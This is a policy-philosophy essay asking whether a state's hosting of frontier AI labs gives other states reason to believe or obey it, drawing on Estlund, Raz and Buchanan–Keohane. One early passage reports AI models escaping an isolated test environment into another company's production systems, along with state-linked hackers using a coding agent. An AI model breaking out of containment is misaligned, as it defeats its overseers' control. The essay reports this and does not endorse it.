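# Whether private labs' frontier expertise can ground deference to their home states

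## What is being claimed when a state asks for deference because it is home to frontier labs?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The usual Western examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and the usual Chinese ones are Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the most capable models to a small number of firms in the United States and China, and puts two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent.

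Most other countries use what these companies make. Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them log on from outside the United States. Their governments are also paying more attention to AI. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

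Companies do not sign treaties, though, so when states negotiate about AI, a government speaks for the country where a lab has its offices. It is fair to ask whether other states owe that government belief, or even obedience, because the lab is there. A lab's home state is the state whose law governs its headquarters and main operations. Any other state is an outside state for that lab, so China is an outside state for OpenAI, and the United States is one for Moonshot AI.

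### What the labs know

A lab's private knowledge consists mostly of its training methods, unreleased models, test results and incidents. Woodward and Rogoyski give examples. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own, which an outside state could not have looked up before the report. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it made public in November. The hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed to be isolated and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

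Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that until recently governments learned of a new cutting-edge model when the company made it public, or earlier if the company chose to tell them.

The labs' lead is wider in some areas than in others. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI presented a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. One week later the British AI Security Institute and the US government's testing centre published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps to complete, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Two foreign testing bodies therefore had their own measurements of the model within days,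 but tests like these would not tell them how Moonshot had trained it, what the lab was training next, or what had gone wrong along the way.

### Believing and obeying

Epistemic deference is believing what another party says because it is better placed to know. Suppose American officials tell Kenya's government that an unreleased model can break into the control software of Kenya's power grid. Kenya's government cannot check this, but it believes the officials and then decides for itself whether to spend money on new software.

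Practical deference is doing what another party decides instead of acting on one's own judgement. For example, if the United States rules a model fit for sale and Kenya thinks it needs another six months of testing, Kenya defers in this sense if it lets the model in anyway because it treats the decision as America's to make.

Practical deference requires much more. A patient can believe a doctor's diagnosis and still refuse the operation. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from "you know better" to "you are in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. Being in charge in this sense requires legitimacy, the moral standing to make decisions that others have reason to accept as binding. Legitimacy is different from regulatory capacity, which is a government's staff, money, legal powers and skill for examining and controlling an industry. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran 2026), a review of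 writing on AI sovereignty, treats the two as "distinct evaluative questions", and a home state could fall short on either. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them. The firms supply many of the critical resources, although no democratic process ordinarily authorises the way they run themselves.

Belfield's paper offers an example of legitimacy changing while expertise stays much the same. He proposed that the United States, its allies and the companies carry out frontier training together, and listed as one advantage that such a project could be more legitimate than one led by Big Tech or by a single state. Many of the engineers would presumably come from the same American firms in each version, but different parties would take part in the decisions.

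### The argument written out

Officials rarely lay the case out in full, so it has to be reconstructed. Here it is as five numbered premises, the fifth of which is really the conclusion:

1. The frontier labs know more than anyone else about the most capable AI systems.
2. The government of a lab's home state has that knowledge too.
3. That government reports the knowledge faithfully to other states, and uses it faithfully in its own decisions.
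4. Better knowledge gives a party a claim on other people's belief, or on their obedience.
5. So outside states should defer to the home state.

The first premise is the most plausible of the five, though the Kimi K3 tests suggest that it is a little overstated. Even if it is true, it supports the conclusion less than one might think, because it is about companies and the conclusion is about governments. Rolex's headquarters are in Geneva, but that doesn't give the Swiss government expertise in watchmaking. The conclusion depends on the firms' knowledge reaching the government, and premise 2 merely asserts that it does.

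Comparisons with nuclear weapons tend to obscure this step. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports one made by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, when he chaired a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. "Just as with the atom back then", he said, the international community must now regulate. The comparison may be fine as an argument for regulation. But the American government funded and directed the first atomic weapons programme, so premise 2 needed almost no argument in that case. With AI, the companies own the laboratories, hire the researchers and decide what to write down.

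Premise 3 is about honesty and competence. A government that knows everything its labs know may still have reasons to slant what it passes on, particularly when it believes it is in a race. The two kinds of deference separate at premise 4, because a reason to believe a test result is much weaker than a reason to accept a ruling. This difference also matters for the conclusion. Someone who says that outside states should "defer" to Washington might mean only that they should take its warnings seriously, which is hard to object to, or that they should let it decide, and it is worth finding out which before agreeing.

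### What the two governments have said

The fullest American text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It calls the United States "the global leader" on data centres, computing hardware and models, and aims to "leverage this advantage into an enduring global alliance". One passage comes close to premises 1 and 2. According to this passage, because America leads on capabilities, the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have before long, and the government should therefore evaluate those models together with the labs and recruit leading AI researchers into federal agencies. The passage treats hosting the labs as a source of early warning, but it sets out a plan to acquire knowledge rather than a claim to have it, and the stated purpose is national defence. It does not mention informing other states or any duty on their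 part to believe what they are told.

Practical deference comes up more openly under export controls. In its plan, the White House says the United States should "encourage partners and allies to follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", meaning that they should not sell rivals what American firms may not. If allies backfill anyway, it recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Allies who complied would be acting on an American decision, but the reason they are offered is a penalty, which works just as well on a state that thinks the decision foolish. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Emily Kilcrease remarked that allies already know the threat well and that more positive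 inducements would help. Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign capitals are already nervous about depending on US cloud providers.

Kratsios made the most direct appeal to the labs' location in his New Delhi speech, where he called America "the birthplace of AI and the home of the frontier companies" and said that the "gold standard in AI is made in America". Yet a few minutes later he said that AI governance has to be local, and that the United States would rather work with other countries' technologies and languages than impose global standards. Taken at face value, this is nearly the opposite of demanding practical deference.

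American statements at the UN have the same double character. In 2025 the United States told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". In September 2026 Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he added that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice and continue to lead the world safely and responsibly. Meanwhile, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration's export programme aims to have American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide.

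So the claim to deference is only implied. None of these officials says that other states ought to believe or obey the United States because the labs are American. But an outside state that accepted the whole package would be using American models under American standards, with no international body to check them and the US government watching the companies. It would in practice be relying on American judgement about whether the models are safe. The five-premise argument is a reconstruction of what could justify that reliance.

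China's statements rely even less on its being home to labs. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Their summary of the speech includes no appeal to what Chinese companies know. Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. This looks like a bid for leadership based on bringing countries together, and it does not seem to rest on a claim to superior knowledge.

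AI incidents are one area where the two home states may soon need to believe each other. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on such incidents, reached around the time of the September meetings. Before the talks, the US treasury secretary had spoken of a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. If American officials notify Beijing of an accident at OpenAI, Chinese officials will have to assess premises 2 and 3 for a single incident, asking whether the Americans know what happened and whether they are telling all of it.

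### Who disputes it

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew a different conclusion from the same facts about who leads. He told the General Assembly, in a speech that Xinhua reported, that countries leading in the technology must share information on emerging safety risks. On that view, being home to the labs gives a state a duty to other states, which it fulfills by sharing that information.

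Others object to being left out of the decisions. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian-sponsored draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and Cuba argued in the debate that developing countries need a meaningful role in setting the rules, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The count does not show a simple split between states with frontier labs and states without them.

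 The European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan, outside states for most purposes, objected as well, several of them on grounds of procedure.

At the Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to set safeguards, and Kratsios answered that worries about control did not justify new global governance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the companies. Borenstein and Peltz quote him as saying, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". This is an unusually clear case of epistemic deference in diplomacy, and Miliband deferred directly to the labs rather than to their home government.

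Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, makes the scholarly version of the objection in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on a book about global AI governance. He grants that states keep a good deal of power, but argues that their formal authority "no longer maps neatly" onto the places where the decisive power now lies. Private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He points to the Global Digital Compact, adopted by UN members in 2024, in which states commit to making their digital legislation comply with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

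His essay argues from examples, and some of them count against his conclusion. As he says himself, American export controls on advanced chips have in practice limited who can develop frontier systems. I think he establishes a claim fairly securely, but it is narrower than the decline of the state.

A government may be able to cut off a rival's chip supply yet have little say in the decisions of the companies it hosts and share little of their understanding. This counts against premise 2, but it leaves open whether control over chips gives other states a different kind of reason to comply.

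### Which state is home?

A lab's "home" could be the state where its owner is based or the state where its leadership works. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, because Google bought the original British firm in 2014. When Woodward and Rogoyski count two producing states, they must be classifying Google's Gemini models by owner, as American. Classifying them by where the lab's leadership works would make Britain a third home state. The definition given earlier does not settle which is right, because a lab's headquarters and main operations can fall under different countries' laws.

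For tax purposes one could just pick a rule for deciding which state is a lab's home, but the choice matters for the deference argument because each rule gives a different reason to defer. If the reason is that officials learn from having experts nearby, Britain has a decent claim to be heard on Gemini, perhaps as good as America's. If the reason is ownership, the American claim is stronger, but ownership shows whose courts and regulators can give the parent company orders, not which officials understand the model.

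Staffing further complicates the link between a lab's expertise and its home state. American labs employ many foreign nationals, and the US government has not treated presence on American soil as decisive. An export directive of June 2026 required licences before Anthropic could provide two of its models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. If an Indian citizen who trains models in San Francisco moves back to Bangalore, some of the expertise that premise 1 credits to the labs goes with her. The Indian government learns nothing from her move until she tells its officials something, just as the American government learns nothing from her former colleagues until they tell its officials something.

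## Can better knowledge give one state authority over another?

Suppose the first three premises of the five-premise argument are true, so the American government knows everything that OpenAI and Anthropic know about their models and tells other governments the truth. Kenya still wouldn't have to admit a model that Washington had cleared unless better knowledge gives a party a claim on other people's belief or obedience, which is the fourth premise.

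Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether better knowledge gives authority over others, nearly always with citizens and rulers in mind. Plato wanted the wise to rule. John Stuart Mill wanted almost everyone to have a vote, but thought educated people should have more than one. David Estlund introduced the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best, which he opposes.

### From being right to being in charge

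Estlund explained the expert/boss fallacy in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who holds that voters are irrational about economics. Estlund supposed for the sake of argument that economists know better, but he could not find a principle that would justify giving them more votes. The obvious candidate, that whoever knows best what should be done may make and enforce the laws, would give Catholics a right to rule if Catholic doctrine were true. If they were powerful enough, no one else would have to agree that it was. In *On Bosses*, a later post in the debate, he added that he meant the question "What makes you boss?" seriously and that some people can answer it. He did not accept "Because I know best" as an answer, even when it is true.

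Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that patients' obedience to doctors doesn't show that expertise alone gives authority, because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The doctor's expertise explains why it is sensible to consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, which is why it is tempting to base its authority on expertise alone.

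Estlund requires that a justification of authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope knows God's will, atheists may reasonably refuse to live under laws that rest on Catholic doctrine, whereas a Nazi's objection doesn't carry that weight. Estlund leaves the boundary between qualified and unqualified views largely open, which is a weakness, but he needs only the claim that reasonable people will dispute any proposed expert's credentials. He puts the difficulty as "Who will know the knowers?" in *Making truth safe for democracy*.

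Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a hard case for Estlund, because it is unreasonable to deny that education helps people govern well. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund answers with the demographic objection, which is that educated people may also have other traits that damage their judgement. If they were more racist than everyone else, for example, their racism might cancel the benefit of their education. The same could be true of a home state's officials, since those closest to the labs might understand the models best and also be the keenest to see the labs succeed.

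Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) objects in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that education might go along with less racism, in which case the demographic argument favours Mill. Estlund can appeal to undiscovered biases instead, but Lippert-Rasmussen answers that an objection doesn't qualify if it applies equally to every alternative, and a system of equal votes may have undiscovered biases too.

On this reply, Kenya cannot reject American rulings merely because American officials might have a hidden bias, since Kenyan officials might have one too. It needs a specific reason for suspicion. Between states such a reason is usually easy to find, because the home state taxes the labs and may get military advantages from their models. Estlund's objection may therefore be stronger against a foreign government than against Mill's graduates.

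Lippert-Rasmussen complains that Estlund makes epistocracy sound like despotism. Expert rule could be limited by subject, with judges' votes counting for more in a referendum on criminal justice, for example, and teachers' votes in one on schools. A home state could likewise ask other states to defer to it only on frontier AI, and defer to them on subjects they know better.

### Authority as a service

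The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the theory that best suits a home state's claim to deference. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying it than by judging alone. A legitimate authority's directive replaces her own weighing of those reasons, rather than counting as one more reason to weigh.

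The reasons that count are those of whoever obeys. Kenya has reasons to protect its power grid, to get good diagnostic software into its hospitals and to keep its businesses competitive. An American ruling would have authority over Kenya only if following it helped Kenya act on those reasons better than its own judgement would. Any benefit to American companies would count only where Kenya had reason to care about it.

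Raz also allows that on some matters, such as choosing a spouse, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Critics still think his test accepts too many authorities as legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* examines two versions of this objection and takes more seriously Scott Hershovitz's version, that the test cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator.

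Another critic, Stephen Darwall, objects that Raz's test confuses authority with good advice. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter 2019) retells his example of a financial expert who tells you how to save for retirement. You would act better on your own reasons if you treated her instructions as orders, but she still has no authority over you, and you don't have to answer to her if you ignore them. Raz conceded that expertise alone is not enough, but replied that it matters when combined with other considerations, such as a need for coordination.

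Peter still defends a role for expertise. She doubts Darwall's assumption that people are not accountable for their beliefs in the same way as for their actions. Someone who believes a falsehood when contrary evidence is readily available to him can be blamed for it, and the same can hold for his beliefs about what he ought to do. If so, knowing what people have reason to do can ground authority over them.

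To distinguish authority from advice, she adds a condition, borrowed from David Enoch, that the directive must trigger a reason. If you remind a friend that it is his grandmother's birthday, you point out a reason to call her that he already had. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing triggers a reason by changing the situation so that drivers now have to stop. A directive can do the same. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and once an authority names a side, such as the left, that general need becomes a reason to drive on the left.

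Most of what a home state might say about AI would only inform other states about reasons they already have. If American officials report that a model is safe enough to sell, Kenya is better informed about its reasons, but the reasons themselves are unchanged. The case for obedience is much stronger when states need one of them to coordinate their actions, though this is much rarer. Suppose that copies of a stolen model are running in data centres in five countries, and that all five must disconnect them at the same minute to stop the copies from spreading. If the government that understands the model names the minute, its instruction gives the other four a new reason to disconnect them then.

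The main limit Peter sets is that expertise cannot ground authority where people validly contest the experts' claims. This can happen with political questions such as abortion or climate policy, which mix values with facts that are hard to establish. Governments must still decide these questions, and their decisions can still be legitimate on a second ground, mutual accountability, as when two people who cannot tell which of them is right agree to appoint an arbitrator. Peter also holds that an authority loses legitimacy if it disregards good available expertise. That warning applies to outside states as well as home states.

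### Picking out the expert

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, accepts the idea of authority as a service but argues that it gives experts very little political power. On his account, obeying an expert makes sense because it compensates for one's own unreliability. It can do so only if one is better at identifying the expert and working out what she requires than at judging the original question, and by a wide enough margin to offset her own mistakes. Someone who is as bad at choosing experts as at making the decision gains nothing by obeying, even if a perfect adviser is available. Viehoff calls this the non-compensation argument.

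How easily people can identify an expert depends on the subject. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and so can find a good shoemaker. But people can check someone's record of moral judgements only against their own considered views, which differ. Citizens who looked carefully for a moral expert would therefore choose different ones. This rules out political authority based on moral expertise, because political authority needs most of a community to follow the same person. Viehoff calls this second requirement convergence.

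Testing can settle only some claims about frontier AI. If a lab says its model can find a flaw in a grid's control software, engineers can look for the flaw, and if they find it, the warning was correct. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that governments can sometimes evaluate a foreign lab's model themselves. The claim that a model is safe enough for schools cannot be checked in the same way, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable even when they agree on every test result.

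With two home states, governments would also find it hard to agree on which one to follow. Some would find Washington the more credible judge, others Beijing, and some would trust neither. This disagreement doesn't matter if Kenya is deciding only for itself whether to follow America, but it matters a good deal if the five countries with the stolen model have to act at the same minute.

People sometimes benefit from an expert without knowing that she is one, as when a child obeys its parents because they are its parents and gains from their better judgement. Viehoff doubts that this would work in politics. If people obey whoever has some visible feature, others have an incentive to acquire the feature without the knowledge, and the followers won't notice when those they obey lack the knowledge. Being home to a frontier lab is a visible feature. An outside state could sensibly use it as a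 rough sign that a government is worth listening to, provided that it kept checking whether the sign was still reliable, which a state that followed Washington or Beijing out of habit would not do.

Viehoff leaves room for one kind of authority based on expertise. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot carry out the resuscitation himself tells you what to do. You ought to do it because he says so. He needs no moral expertise, since you already have a duty to help. His authority depends on that duty and covers only the resuscitation. Viehoff sets such cases aside because governments normally claim much more, telling people what to do all things considered. But a home state could claim less, and most of Viehoff's argument would not apply to a claim as limited as the doctor's.

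### Worse judges with better options

Lippert-Rasmussen argues against inferring authority from knowledge, even when everyone agrees who the experts are, because the options open to a decision-maker can depend on who is deciding. People may resist experts' orders but accept losing a vote, or they may work harder to carry out a decision they helped make. So even experts who always choose the best option open to them can do worse than ordinary people who choose imperfectly but have better options.

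For example, suppose the home state, acting alone, can choose between policies worth 50 and 60, and picks the 60. A group of states deciding together could choose between policies worth 70 and 80, because each member would enforce a common policy at home. If the group mistakenly picks the 70, it still gets a better result than the home state, even though the home state chose better from its own options.

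Control of dangerous models might well be like this, because it needs local inspectors and data-centre operators in many countries to cooperate. Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that full cooperation with the expert would be better still, but people may accept an expert's authority and still be unable to summon the effort they would put into a decision of their own. He rightly calls the argument modest, since it shows that greater expertise doesn't always warrant authority but leaves open how often it does.

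He briefly mentions that it may be better for a people to run its own affairs even when experts from another people would decide more wisely. His argument relies little on this point, because Estlund's project rules out appeals to the value of self-government in itself. The point is harder to leave out when the experts are foreign officials.

### What changes between states

The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, so neither the United States nor Kenya has a legal right to govern the other. Their equal legal standing does not make the two governments equally well informed, and it gives neither a reason to disbelieve a sound warning.

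Sovereignty does not protect bad decisions in quite the way that personal freedom does. In *Sovereignty, International Law and Democracy*, Besson agrees with most of Jeremy Waldron's argument that a state's sovereignty is not like an individual's autonomy. A person who ignores good medical advice mainly harms himself, but a government that ignores good advice about the power grid leaves other people without electricity. If some decisions are a state's own to make, as choosing a spouse is a person's own, it must be because the state's people have an interest in making them.

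Consent is the obvious source of authority between states. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) examine how far it can justify the authority of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which implies that those subject to the rules have what they call content-independent reasons to comply. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks pointless. Similarly, if an American ruling had authority over Kenya, Kenya would have a reason to comply regardless of the ruling's merits.

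Buchanan and Keohane think that state consent is not enough to give an institution the right to rule. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. A weak democracy may consent only because refusing would hurt it too much, as with membership of the World Trade Organization, and such consent is hardly voluntary. A state that accepted American rulings because it would otherwise lose access to American models would be in the same position. Buchanan and Keohane still give consent a large role, and presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights.

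On top of consent, they ask that an institution avoid serious injustice, live up to its own declared procedures and goals, and provide benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly improve on. They wrote these standards for institutions that many states share, but it is hard to see why a single government issuing rules to foreigners should face easier ones. If anything, it should face stricter ones, given their worry that democratic governments tend to disregard foreigners' interests. Kenyans harmed by an American administration cannot vote against it, as Americans can.

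Buchanan and Keohane argue that insiders usually know more about an institution than outsiders do, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it meets the standards for legitimacy. If it persistently withholds the information they need, they should presume it illegitimate, much as a buyer becomes suspicious of a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. This is a problem for the home state, whose claim to authority rests on knowing things other states don't. By this standard, it must give up much of that advantage before it can expect them to obey.

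Some arguments for authority rely less on consent. Scherz, in *You Can’t Tell Me What to Do!*, takes up Raz's service conception for states, where an institution's authority depends on the reasons that the states under it have. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy from their results, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. A home state could borrow both arguments, though neither is about one state governing another. It would then have to show that the results were good for the states that obeyed.

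### Following on one subject

A government could have ordinary reasons to bind itself on a single narrow subject. Buchanan and Keohane note that it can be in one's interest to treat an institution's rules as binding if one would do worse by assessing each rule separately. A small state with a dozen AI specialists might well be in that position. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends what she calls limited epistocracy, in which expert institutions rule on subjects outside politics that have become politically urgent. To keep citizens included, she wants these institutions to issue only directives that leave people several workable options. A home state's directive might list four acceptable ways to secure a model and let the outside state choose.

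Whether an outside state decides better by following the home state depends largely on how often their interests conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that the outside state must make many decisions about frontier models, and that when it judges alone it decides as its own reasons require 70 per cent of the time. If it follows the home state, that rises to 85 per cent where their interests align, because the home state knows more. It falls to 40 per cent where their interests conflict, because the home state uses its knowledge for its own ends.

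If interests conflict in a third of cases, following yields:

(2/3 × 85) + (1/3 × 40) = 70 per cent

The outside state does exactly as well by following the home state as it did alone. The conflicts cancel out the benefit of the home state's extra knowledge, and if they were any more frequent, the outside state would do worse by following than by deciding alone.

The break-even point falls quickly as the outside state's own skill improves. A state that is right 60 per cent of the time on its own gains from following the home state if conflicts arise in fewer than about 56 per cent of cases. For a state that is right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is about 11 per cent. A government with good specialists of its own therefore has much less reason to follow, even if the home state still knows far more.

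The outside state would do better if it could tell when interests align and when they conflict. It could then follow in the first case and judge for itself in the second, and it would be right 80 per cent of the time. Even if it sorted only four cases in five correctly, it would be right 76 per cent of the time. But if it cannot sort them at all, it has to judge the policy of following by its net effect. Viehoff says the same of any policy of obedience whose good and bad periods look alike to those who follow it.

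The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they probably aren't. If a mistake does twice as much harm where interests conflict, then judging alone does as much harm as 40 ordinary mistakes per hundred decisions, and following does as much as 50. The example also assumes that the outside state judges equally well in both kinds of case. Real figures would be very hard to get, so a government could not use the formula to settle the question, but it could still consider whether each figure is likely to be high or low.

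The example is about obeying the home state, and it is a weaker objection to believing what that state reports. The 40 per cent arises because the home state makes the decision and serves its own interests. An honest home state that only shared its test results could not do this damage, since the outside state would apply the same facts to its own aims. Believing has less of an advantage over obeying when the home state's honesty is in doubt, but the outside state can still discount a suspicious report, which it could not do with a ruling it had promised to obey.

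Suppose Kenya signs a two-year agreement to follow American instructions during AI emergencies. Its signature gives it a duty to follow them within the agreement's limits. American expertise was Kenya's reason for signing, just as a surgeon's skill is a reason for consenting to an operation.

A home state might answer that consent should not be necessary when the danger crosses borders. Estlund's idea of normative consent offers some support for this. He argues that if it would be morally wrong to refuse an authority, refusing doesn't free you from it. Perhaps it would be wrong for Kenya to refuse to help contain a model that threatened its neighbours. But Estlund's example of an authority that people could not rightly refuse is a jury system, whose verdicts bind even when they are mistaken. They bind because the system uses testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation, which anyone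 with a qualified point of view can see tend towards the truth. A ruling that one government reaches in private, about companies it wants to succeed, has none of these features. Normative consent would more plausibly support a procedure in which outside states could question the evidence.

### Where expertise is enough

Better knowledge can support epistemic deference on a fairly wide range of technical questions, such as what a model can do, how it failed, and whether a repair works. The case for deference is good where outsiders can check some of the home state's earlier reports and that state has little to gain from misleading them. A warning from Washington that an American model is dangerous is more credible than a reassurance that it is safe, because the warning may cost an American company sales.

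Even here, "claim" is a misleading word for what the knowledge gives. Viehoff asks why respecting experts should require obeying them, when one could listen carefully or give them trophies. One can also ask why it should require believing them. Kenya should believe a well-supported warning from the United States because it has a power grid to protect. If it ignores the warning and the grid fails, it wrongs the people who lose their electricity, not the United States.

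Practical deference needs much more. It is easiest to justify in cases like the doctor on the plane or the five countries with the stolen model, where everyone already shares the aim, the question is technical, and people have to act quickly or together. Outside states should agree to the arrangement in advance, limit it to those cases, and be able to leave it. They should also have some reason to think that conflicts of interest will be rare. A shutdown instruction during an incident could meet these conditions.

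Better knowledge would not ordinarily give one state authority over another's decision to permit the sale of a model, because that decision depends on how much risk a country will accept and for whose benefit.

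## Does a home government know what its labs know?

American officials who warn Kenya about an unreleased model may have tested it themselves, or they may be repeating what the company told them. In the second case, Kenya might as well ask the company. Premise 2 credits the home government with its labs' knowledge, so it matters what a government must do to count as knowing something.

### When a group knows something

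Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know a fact that none of its members has in mind. Alexander Bird argues in *Social Knowing* (2010) that it can. He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a minor field and dies. The referees and the few readers also die or forget the paper. Years later, a researcher who needs the result finds it through an index and builds on it. In Bird's view, science knew the result the whole time because anyone who needed it could find it.

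Bird thinks a group can know things only if it has arrangements that do for it roughly what perception and reasoning do for a person, so a collection of documents isn't enough by itself. These arrangements must produce statements, such as journal articles, and make those statements more likely to be true, as peer review does. The statements must also influence what the group does or investigates next.

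Jennifer Lackey objects in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014) that knowing a fact normally puts someone in a position to act on it, and a community can't act on a paper that everyone has forgotten. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she argues that a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, the people whose decisions count on the matter, believe it on grounds that fit together. The belief is justified only if it would also survive the members sharing all their relevant evidence. If the intelligence officials responsible for a model think it harmless, but the energy department has a test result that would change their minds, the government isn't justified in thinking the model harmless, however carefully each office has worked.

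The two accounts disagree about a test report that sits unread in a classified archive. On Bird's account, the government could know what is in the report as long as officials who needed it could readily find it. Lackey's account also requires decision-makers to have absorbed its contents. An outside state has good reason to prefer Lackey's stricter standard, since it would be relying on what the home government says and does, and an unread report affects neither. CNAS (2025) recalls a similar failure in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the US government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but that different agencies held different pieces.

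Between them, Bird and Lackey suggest a practical test. A government knows what its labs know on some matter if it can get the information, if it has people who can understand and check it, and if the officials who make decisions use it. The answer can differ from one matter to the next. A government might know whether a model can write working malware without knowing how the company trained it.

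A government does not meet any part of the test just because a lab is in its country. OpenAI's engineers, for example, are not operative members of the State Department. "America" knows what they know in a loose sense, but Kenya deals with government officials, who may not know it.

### What Washington can get

The US government has better access to frontier models than most governments. It tests them through a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

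Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models. On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the two older partnerships continue on updated terms. The five companies did not include Meta, whose leaders the White House invited to an AI signing ceremony later that month.

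The agreements give officials access that outsiders cannot easily get. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the companies had not yet released. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is valuable because testers can learn little about whether a model is able to write malware from a public version that refuses to do so. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

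The figure of 40 is less informative than it looks because the agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations were of each kind or how deep they went. NIST also doesn't mention training methods or the companies' plans for their next models in its announcement.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 built on these agreements. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The director of the National Security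 Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count. Under a further clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would apparently not qualify, even though the testing centre's remit includes biological and chemical risks.

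Trump nearly didn't sign it. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

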